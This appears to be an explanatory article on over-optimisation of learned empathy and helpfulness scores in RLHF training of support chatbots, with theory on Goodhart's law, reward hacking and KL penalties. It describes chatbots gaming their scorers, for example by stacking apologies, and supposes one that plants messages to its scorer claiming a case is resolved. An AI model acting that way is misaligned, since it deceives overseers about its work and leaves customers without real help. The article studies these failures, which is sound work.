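# Over-optimisation of a learned empathy or helpfulness score in the training of support chatbots

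## How a support chatbot is trained against a learned empathy score

A support chatbot is a language model that answers people who have a problem, such as a late payment or an anxiety attack. Companies want its replies to be helpful and often empathetic too. Neither quality has a formula, and hiring people to grade every reply during training would be slow and expensive. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model or scorer, to predict the grades that people would give. They then use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

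The scorer only approximates human judgement, so a chatbot optimised strongly enough for the score can learn to give replies that score well but don't help the customer. Over-optimisation means continuing to train after the real quality of the replies starts to fall, while their score keeps rising.

### One message through the pipeline

Training starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). If a customer writes, "My refund is two weeks late and I can't pay rent," such a model might well continue the complaint instead of answering it. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model to imitate good replies that people have written to similar messages. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this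 stage to build InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method became standard.

The fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference policy, a fixed copy against which developers measure later changes. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here it is the chatbot, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over every reply y it might give to the message x.

Next, the fine-tuned model writes several replies to the refund message, and labellers compare them and say which they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that tone and politeness rarely have one correct answer, and that people find it easier to choose between two replies than to write an ideal one. Ouyang's labellers ranked between four and nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. A language model can also replace the labellers,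 which is cheaper but passes that model's biases on to the scorer.

To make the scorer, developers usually take a language model, remove the layer that predicts tokens and put in one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The probability that a labeller prefers reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

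Suppose the scorer gives 1.5 to a reply that apologises and says when the money will arrive, and 0.4 to a reply that recites the refund policy. The difference is 1.1, so the model predicts that labellers will prefer the first reply 75% of the time. If the difference were 2.2, the prediction would be 90%. Fitting means adjusting the scorer to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both would leave it at 75%, and a score of 1.5 means nothing without another score to compare it with.

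The scorer makes many mistakes from the start. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Scorers trained on some groups of these labellers predicted those groups' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and other labellers' choices with 69.6%. The labellers were also not the customers, and had to guess what a prompt's writer wanted from its text alone. A labeller who has never missed a rent payment may guess badly what a customer who has missed one wants.

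Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The policy writes a reply to the refund message, the scorer gives the reply a number, and an algorithm (in InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) updates the policy to make replies that scored well more likely and others less likely. This process repeats many thousands of times with other messages. In InstructGPT, each episode ended after one reply, so a reward assigned this way would not reflect whether the customer later got the refund.

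The learned score is the proxy reward, and the actual quality of the reply, which the score is meant to measure, is the gold reward. Nobody can observe the gold reward directly, but human judges can approximate it. In synthetic experiments, researchers substitute a separate and usually larger reward model for the gold reward, so they can plot both quantities throughout a run.

### The penalty for moving away

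Developers seldom maximise the score alone. Liu and colleagues give the usual objective, which subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty (many papers write β), and the exact optimum is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted towards high-scoring replies. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. In words, it is the average, over replies that the trained policy gives, of the logarithm of how much more probable each reply has become:

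$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y|x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the reference policy opened 20% of its replies to the refund message with an apology, the trained policy opens 80% that way, and nothing else has changed. The divergence is 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln ¼, or about 0.83 nats. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at each token. They added it to reduce over-optimisation of the scorer. PPO separately limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference.

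### Why the scorer stays frozen

Developers normally keep the scorer fixed while they train the policy. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can alternate between the two, collecting fresh comparisons on the newest policy and fitting a new scorer to them, although most of their own comparisons came from the supervised models. Developers avoid refitting mostly because it requires new labels and more computing each time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls retraining the scorer at each iteration computationally prohibitive. Keeping the scorer fixed also lets developers compare scores from the first and last days of training.

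The scorer's accuracy figure describes its performance on replies like those in the labelled comparisons. Once the policy shifts, it produces text that was rare or absent in those comparisons, and the scorer's accuracy on that text is not guaranteed. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a scorer that had accidentally learned to give high marks to any reply containing an apology. The policy picked up the pattern and apologised persistently for inflated rewards, and the training run collapsed. This is a single case, but it is a concern for customer-service models because the refund message does call for one apology, and a scorer with this flaw would not discourage more.

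### What an empathy scorer measures

Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) give the most explicit scale in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. They worked with clinical psychologists and used posts from TalkLife, a peer-support platform, and from mental health forums on Reddit. Their scale has three components, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points, for a total between 0 and 6. The examples below all reply to a person who has written that an anxiety attack is about to start.

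| Component | What it covers | Weak (1 point) | Strong (2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Warmth, compassion or concern that the supporter expresses | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | An understanding of what the person feels or has lived through | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Questions about feelings that the person has not stated | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

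A reply that contains only advice or only facts scores 0 out of 6. In the refund example, "Your bank rejected the payment because your card had expired; I have sent it again and it will arrive on Thursday" scores 0. "I feel so sad for you. This must be frightening. Are you feeling alone with this right now?" scores 6 because it meets the written definition of a strong response on all three components. That reply would also score 6 in answer to many other messages, and it gives the customer neither the refund nor a date for it.

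Sharma and colleagues trained three classifiers, one per component, on direct labels rather than pairwise preferences. Eight trained crowdworkers labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and responses, with fairly good agreement (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). On TalkLife, the classifiers were right 80% of the time for emotional reactions, 87.5% for interpretations and 87% for explorations. These figures slightly overstate how good the classifiers are. About 78% of the TalkLife responses contained no interpretation, so a model that always answered "none" for that component would be right about 78% of the time. Typical errors included labelling "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation.

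In the same experiments, when Sharma and colleagues hid the seeker's post from the classifiers, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points on any component. A stricter measure, which gives the rarer labels equal weight, fell by as much as eight points. Even so, the classifiers can reach most of their verdicts from the response alone. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a separate finding that models trained on these data tend to ignore the seeker's context. Sharma's group built the scale to give feedback to human volunteers, whose responses averaged 1.09 out of 6, and at that level expressing more empathy is probably good. A year later, *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used the classifiers as a reward for reinforcement learning, which makes their weaknesses matter much more.

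### Empathy scores and helpfulness scores

A general helpfulness scorer learns from broader judgements. Ouyang's labellers judged whether a reply followed the instruction and met the intention behind it, on tasks from brainstorming to summarising. Such a scorer ought to favour the reply with the Thursday date, but it may undervalue the acknowledgement that an upset person wants first. Users quoted in *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) complained that chatbots offered solutions before showing any understanding of their feelings.

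A support reply often needs to be both empathetic and helpful. *EIBench* (2026), a test of emotion management with simulated users, includes a customer who threatens bad reviews and demands a full refund 35 days after purchase, when the policy allows 14. The untrained model repeated the policy at every turn, and the customer became angrier. After training, the model named the customer's feeling, asked what was really wrong and offered a concrete remedy within the policy, which the customer accepted.

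Empathy is harder to score than helpfulness. Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue in *Echo-N1* (2025) that it lacks a common standard, because a reply that seems natural to an expressive person may seem intrusive to a guarded one. They add that human labellers drift towards what they would like to hear themselves. To address this, they had a language model infer each user's preferences from the conversation, write replies of graded quality and improve the weak ones. They then trained the scorer on pairs of better and worse replies. Needs also change within a conversation. A customer seeking a refund may want acknowledgement now and a payment date two messages later, but most empathetic reinforcement learning applies the same criteria at every turn, according to *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

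Training against an empathy classifier does not always produce a more empathetic chatbot than training against a general-purpose reward model. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards on one 7-billion-parameter model, using an emotional-intelligence test that a language model marks out of 100. The untrained model scored 60.1. Training with narrow empathy classifiers gave 59.7, and training with a general-purpose reward model gave 62.3. Their own reward, which combines several judgements of empathy, reached 66.6, but a language model supplied that reward as well as the test marks, so both may favour some of the same qualities in a response.

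### What "genuine" can mean here

Definitions of empathy usually have two parts. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (2022) adopts a definition from the psychologist Carl Rogers that covers both taking another person's perspective and simulating that person's emotion in one's own body. Researchers can test the first part by studying chatbot replies, but no reward score can show whether a language model feels anything.

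For a chatbot, genuine empathy can mean that the reply correctly identifies what the person feels and why, that it fits this person and not just anyone in distress, and that it leaves the person better off. Studies of over-optimisation measure these things or proxies for them, not felt emotion. The Sharma scale is slightly odd because its example of a strong emotional reaction is a supporter reporting their own sadness. That report may be true when a volunteer writes it, but a chatbot would score two points for the same sentence whether or not it felt anything.

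Wang and colleagues come closer to the working definition. They score how well the chatbot analyses the user's state, how well its reply expresses that understanding, and how the reply is likely to affect the user. They combine the scores with a harmonic mean, so one low score reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.2 give 0.43 instead of 0.73. In one of their examples, a mother mentions that her baby is asleep and the house is quiet. A warm reply about peaceful moments fails because, to the simulated mother, it sounds like a customer-service template and misses how tired she is. A weakness of this method is that the mother's reaction comes from a language model.

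Ratings from real users are harder to collect. Sharma and colleagues warn that the empathy expressed in a text may differ from what its reader perceives, and that asking people in distress for ratings is ethically risky. Indirect signals such as likes and replies can also disagree. On TalkLife, responses with strong explorations drew 44% fewer likes than those with none, but 47% more replies.

### Scorer error, reward hacking and over-optimisation

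Scorer error is any gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward. It exists before policy training begins, and much of it is harmless noise. Liu and colleagues stress that the error that matters is the error on the replies that optimisation selects, which can be large even when the average error on the labelled comparisons is small.

Reward hacking means earning proxy reward through features that do not add the intended quality, such as a fourth apology. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a stricter, formal definition, under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward.

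Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes over-optimisation as a pattern in training in which the true objective improves and then worsens while the training metric keeps climbing. He distinguishes it from over-fitting, in which a model learns its training data too narrowly and does poorly on new data. A scorer can predict new comparisons of a familiar kind well and still give misleading scores once the chatbot's replies have moved away from that kind. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, whose experiments *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises, found the same decline without reinforcement learning when they used best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score.

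Suppose that at three points in a run the average proxy reward is 1, 2 and 3, while customers rate the replies 6, 7 and 5 out of 10. By the second point the policy may already be padding its replies with apologies, which is reward hacking, but the replies have also become clearer and customers are happier on balance. Over-optimisation begins only after that, when the ratings fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Others in the field use the term more loosely, and Huang and colleagues apply "reward overoptimization" to the exploitation of spurious patterns itself. The distinction is useful because a reader can spot reward hacking in a single transcript, but detecting over-optimisation requires measuring gold reward, here the customer ratings, at several points in training.

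## Theory: why selecting for a high score can lower real quality

Goodhart's law describes how a score can stop tracking quality once people optimise for it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither wording explains how the collapse happens or how bad it gets. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

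### Four ways for a score and quality to separate

Regressional errors come from noise. For example, a labeller may have been tired, or the scorer may react to an irrelevant word, so some replies to the refund message score higher than they deserve. Choosing the highest-scoring replies selects partly for quality and partly for luck, so the chosen replies are on average worse than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

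Extremal errors appear when optimisation pushes replies outside the range of the scorer's training data. Suppose the labelled replies contain at most two sympathetic sentences, and the true quality of a reply with *a* such sentences is 2a − a²/2. Zero, one and two sentences are then worth 0, 1.5 and 2, and a scorer that learns "one point per sentence" is nearly right on all of them. At four sentences the score is 4 but the quality is 0, and at six the score is 6 but the quality is −6. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. They also describe a change of regime, where the relationship itself differs at the extremes, as it would if customers stopped reading any reply longer than one screen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates regressional errors to interpolation and extremal errors to extrapolation, and describes extremal errors as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes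 sharply as the system scales up.

In the causal case, a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative replies to the refund message tend to be long, because a payment date, a reason and a next step take up space. A scorer can learn to reward the length itself. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), users tend to prefer longer replies and reward models can pick up that bias. If the chatbot then pads its replies, they get longer but no more informative. (Length also caused trouble in the training of Echo-N1.)

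*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses almost the same example of causal error. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify it differently if somebody merely chose long replies from an existing pool in the mistaken belief that length itself helps. They would call that a regressional or extremal error, because they call an error causal only if somebody intervenes to change something. The distinction matters in practice because best-of-n sampling chooses among replies that the reference policy generated, and the long ones may really be more informative, while reinforcement learning can increase length directly.

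Adversarial errors require a second party with its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the cobra effect, named after a perhaps untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred them to collect the money. A support chatbot would be such a party if it deliberately manipulated its scorer, for instance by ending each reply with a claim, meant for the scorer, that the customer is now calm and the case resolved. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments because their models, which had 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, were too weak. Chatbots in 2026 are much more capable, and Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for such systems.

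### What noise alone can do

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. A reply's score is S = X + Z, where X is its true quality and Z is the scorer's error. We assume that X and Z are independent and normally distributed, and we measure each from its own average, so an average reply has quality 0 and score 0. We want to find the expected quality of a reply with score s.

Split the quality into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, X = bS + e, and choose b so that the remainder is uncorrelated with the score. Because X and Z are independent, the covariance of X with S is just Var(X), and the variance of S is Var(X) + Var(Z). The remainder is uncorrelated with S when Var(X) − b(Var(X) + Var(Z)) = 0. For jointly normal quantities, uncorrelated also means independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. This leaves

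$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S=s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; s$$

Gao and colleagues prove this formula and show that it also holds approximately for noise that stays within a narrow range but is not normally distributed.

If quality has variance 1 and noise has variance 0.5, a reply's expected quality is 1/1.5, or two thirds, of its score. A reply that scores +3 then has an expected quality of +2, and the remaining point is noise. At +6, the expected quality is +4. If the noise variance is 4, the fraction drops to one fifth, and a reply that scores +3 has an expected quality of only +0.6.

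The fraction stays above zero however large the noise is, so a higher score always predicts higher quality. If quality has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, a reply that scores +3 is still worse than one that scores +2 about one time in five. On average, however, choosing the higher score improves quality, and more selection improves it further. Independent normal noise therefore never produces over-optimisation, which *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calls an extreme form of Goodhart's law. Such noise only makes the score overstate quality and wastes part of the training effort.

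In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward did eventually fall, so they infer that either the noise broke the assumptions or another mechanism was at work. They expect that extremal errors were the main cause. Noise could still contribute if very large errors are common enough, since *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that thick-tailed error can make the top scores correlate negatively with the goal.

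### Qualities that the scorer leaves out

Optimising a score can also do damage when the score omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes fewer than L of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing together. The paper's example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective.

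Suppose the true quality of a support reply is the sum of four attributes: warmth, validation of the customer's feelings, correct facts and a usable next step. The reply has limited room, represented here by capping the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. The learned score includes only warmth and validation.

| Point in training | Warmth | Validation | Facts | Next step | Score | True quality |
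|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Trading detail for warmth improves the reply at first, because a curt reply gains more from some warmth than it loses from having less detail. After the middle row, further trades lower its quality, and the final reply is worse than the first.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. In the table that value is 0, so the loss is limited. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the possible loss is unbounded, meaning that optimisation eventually takes true utility below any given level, however low. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable (in mathematical terms, the set of feasible states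 above any given utility is compact). Diminishing returns to each attribute, along with some technical conditions, guarantee this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

These assumptions only partly fit a support chatbot. Warmth and accuracy do not always compete, because one sentence can be both warm and accurate. The harm from a single reply is probably limited, although bad advice to a person in crisis can do a great deal of harm. The theorem also describes optimisation that continues until the proxy nears its maximum, and developers normally stop well before that. The mechanism is still plausible for empathy scores. The Sharma scale gives no points for a payment date, so if the date takes space that another question about feelings could fill, training against that scale favours leaving the date out.

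Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes constant so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain, but this is hard to do for attributes that nobody has listed. The second is to update the objective during the run so that it always rewards the attributes that matter most at that moment. They prove that this improves true utility if the steps between updates are small and the machine doesn't waste resources. In the table, warmth and validation are the right things to reward at the start, but the developers need to update the objective by the middle row.

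### Whether an imperfect scorer can be safe

It would be convenient if some scorers were imperfect but harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this idea precise. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Formally, a pair of reward functions is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

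$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where J is the expected reward of a policy. Ties are allowed, but reversals are not.

Some imperfect proxies pass this test when there are few choices. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms, and its owner values all three equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would rather have the two clean rooms.

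A scorer that ranks every pair of replies correctly can still rank two chatbots wrongly, because a chatbot chooses its replies with probabilities and training compares average scores. Suppose there are three possible replies to the refund message: one gives the payment date (true quality 3), one only sympathises (1) and one is rude (0). The scorer gives them 2.1, 2 and 0, which is the right order. A chatbot that always sympathises has an average score of 2 and an average quality of 1. A chatbot that gives the payment date nine times in ten and is rude the tenth time has an average score of 1.89 and an average quality of 2.7, so the worse chatbot gets the higher score. Training all the way to the maximum score would still produce a chatbot that always gives the payment date, but a step along the way could make the chatbot worse.

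Skalse and colleagues show that this problem is general and conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". Expected reward is a weighted average, so it changes linearly as the weights change. A reversal occurs when a change in policy raises one reward and lowers another. If policies can vary slightly in every direction, two reward functions avoid all reversals only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them is constant and so gives no training signal. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove the problem. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This result applies to a company choosing among ten finished chatbots, but not to one adjusting the probabilities inside a single chatbot.

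Skalse and colleagues also call their definition "arguably too strict", since it counts reversals of any size, even between policies that training would never reach. One excellent chatbot with a very low score is enough to make the score hackable, although training for a high score is unlikely to produce that chatbot. Their theorems also cover only finite environments. Most importantly, a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and they noted in 2022 that developers had usually avoided it in practice with some care. The result rules out a general guarantee for imperfect scorers but doesn't establish how likely or how large the damage is.

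*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to what a developer wants to know. The proxy must correlate with true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy leaves true reward below that policy's level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. If customers rate the base chatbot 6 out of 10, and ratings rise to 7 during training and then fall to 6.5, the chatbot is over-optimised but has not hacked its reward under this definition, because ratings are still above 6.

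### Why the decline can come late

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric account of why quality can rise first and fall later. With three possible replies, each policy is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents a chatbot that always gives the same reply, and the points inside represent mixtures of replies. Longer tasks produce shapes with many more dimensions and flat faces. From any point inside, the expected score rises fastest in one direction and true quality rises fastest in another. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the first direction also raises quality.

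That movement has to stop at the edge of the triangle, because no probability can fall below zero. Training can then raise the score only by moving along the edge, which may lower quality.

Suppose the true qualities are still 3, 1 and 0, but the scorer now gives 2 to the payment date, 3 to sympathy alone and 0 to rudeness. The angle between score and quality is then 60 degrees. A chatbot that starts with all three replies equally likely has an average score of 1.67 and an average quality of 1.33. The steepest path reduces rudeness until none is left, when 40% of replies give the date and 60% only sympathise. The score is then 2.6 and the quality 1.8. After that, the score can rise only if sympathy replaces payment dates, so the run ends with a score of 3 and a quality of 1, below the initial 1.33. Because score and quality both rank rude replies lowest, their disagreement about the other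 two does little harm until the rude ones are gone.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such drops occur in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on the environments they chose, so it is not an estimate for chatbots. Drops were less likely when the angle between the rewards was small and more likely as optimisation continued, as expected from the geometry.

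They also derive a rule that stops training when the score gained per unit of movement falls below a threshold, which depends on the largest angle that could separate the score from true quality. In the refund example, with a limit of 60 degrees, the rule stops training at the edge, where quality is 1.8. In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it also lost an average of between 10% and 44% of that reward, depending on the environment, because it guards against every possible true reward within the allowed angle and not just the actual one. The rule fails if the assumed limit is too small, and estimating the limit for an empathy scorer would take trustworthy judgements of quality, which the scorer was meant to replace.

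### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough

Developers usually check a scorer on held-out pairs, which are labelled comparisons kept out of its training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy as the share of pairs that the scorer ranks correctly under a particular distribution of pairs. The policy's responses move away from that distribution during training, so an error that barely affects the measured accuracy can later matter a great deal.

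Suppose one reference reply in a thousand contains nothing but reassurance. The scorer wrongly ranks these replies above all ordinary ones and gets every other pair right. Only 0.2% of random held-out pairs contain one reply of each kind, so the scorer's accuracy is 99.8%. But if a developer draws a thousand replies and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that it is pure reassurance, because that is the chance that at least one of the thousand is. Reinforcement learning then makes such replies more common. When they reach half of the chatbot's output, half of all pairs contain one reply of each kind, and the same frozen scorer is right only 50% of the time.

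Accuracy is still worth measuring. Razin and colleagues agree that a less accurate scorer is more prone to reward hacking, and *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicts results in best-of-n sampling. Accuracy predicted reinforcement learning results less well, because those also depended on whether the chatbot and the scorer came from the same model family. One likely reason is that best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites several studies that attribute the poor match between reward-model results and later chatbot performance to the reward models' limitations.

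Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate scorer can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the replies the chatbot is likely to write. A less accurate scorer that separates those replies more clearly can raise true quality faster. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support this. In some of them, training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward. A developer who picks the scorer with the highest benchmark accuracy may therefore pick one that trains the chatbot poorly, even without over-optimisation.

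A more relevant test would have people judge pairs of replies from the policy itself at several points in training. Each round needs new labels, and a good result at one point doesn't guarantee a good result after the next thousand updates.

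## Theory: what a KL penalty guarantees and where the guarantee fails

Developers use the KL penalty to keep the chatbot's replies close to the kind the scorer learned from. The penalised objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate what the penalty does when some scores are wrong. It limits how much the chatbot exploits the wrong scores, but it also limits, in the same way, how much the chatbot improves by following the correct ones.

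### The objective and its optimum

For a given message x, the objective from the first section is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives r = λ(ln π* − ln π_ref + ln Z). Substituting this into the objective cancels ln π_ref and leaves an identity that appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

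$$J(\pi) = \lambda \ln Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only policy that maximises the objective.

If one reply scores λ points more than another, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving it rather than the other by e, or about 2.7. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. A value of λ that works well with one scorer may therefore be much too small for another whose scores are more spread out.

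### Three replies to the refund message

Suppose the reference policy can give only three replies to the customer whose refund is late. The scorer rates the first two accurately, but its score for the third is badly wrong.

| Reply | Reference probability | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: specific help | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| B: bland | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| C: long stacked sympathy with no help | 0.01 | 3 | −1 |

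At λ = 1, the formula multiplies A's probability by e, leaves B's alone and multiplies C's by e³. The results are 0.815, 0.69 and 0.201, which add up to 1.706. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12. The table below shows the optimum for three values of λ.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Mean score | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
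| λ = 2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| λ = 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 2.19 | 2.06 | −0.26 |

A weaker penalty always raises the mean score, but it doesn't always raise quality. Quality peaks at about 0.38 when λ is near 1.35, falls back to the reference level when λ is about 0.8, and approaches −1 as λ approaches zero. At first, training mostly replaces bland replies with helpful ones, because C is too rare to matter. C becomes more common than A once e^(2/λ) exceeds 30, which happens when λ falls below about 0.59. The turning point depends on how rare C was before training and how wrong its score is. A developer who sees only the mean score and the divergence can't work out either.

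The penalty also leaves most of the possible improvement unused. If the developer could train on true quality, the same 0.30 nats would raise mean quality to 0.67 instead of 0.36. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. In that paper's experiments on summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, a stronger penalty kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration. A method that suppressed updates where the scorer seemed unreliable reached a higher peak gold reward than any penalty strength in the comparison.

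These figures describe the exact optimum, and real training runs usually stop before reaching it. Stopping early may have much the same effect as the penalty, according to experiments that *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the optimum as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r/λ) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. To make this interpretation literal, they assume that scores are never positive and treat e^r as the probability that a text is acceptable (for example, inoffensive). A smaller λ gives the evidence more weight.

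On this reading, the rise of reply C is a correct inference from false evidence. At λ = 1, C's score implies that it is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be acceptable as A, and the update applies that ratio without correction. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given in their analysis, but acknowledge that it is only a proxy that a language model can exploit.

Korbak and colleagues also explain why developers might want a penalty even with a perfect scorer. Without one, the optimal policy always gives the single highest-scoring reply to each message. They call this distribution collapse and connect it to the repetitive, less fluent text that earlier researchers had observed after reward maximisation. They concede that people may want only the best output for some tasks, but argue that a full distribution still lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and that the single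 most likely output is often poor. The penalty therefore preserves variety whatever the scorer's quality, but its protection against scorer errors depends on what those errors are. They also say that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as λ.

### How training programs apply the penalty

A training program can't add up the divergence over every possible reply, so it estimates the divergence token by token from the replies that it samples. In PPO, the penalty for token t is usually

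$$\lambda\,\big[\ln \pi(y_t|x,y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\big]$$

The program subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the score is normally added only at the last token. If the reference policy would have continued with a payment date and the trained policy writes "I'm so sorry" instead, the penalty applies to the words of the apology, but the score applies to the whole reply.

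Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer algorithm, samples several replies to the same message. It calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the reply's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. GRPO adds the KL penalty directly to the loss, which training minimises. The penalty usually takes the form ρ − 1 − ln ρ for each token, where ρ is the token's reference probability divided by its current one. This estimate is never negative and varies less from sample to sample than the simple log-ratio.

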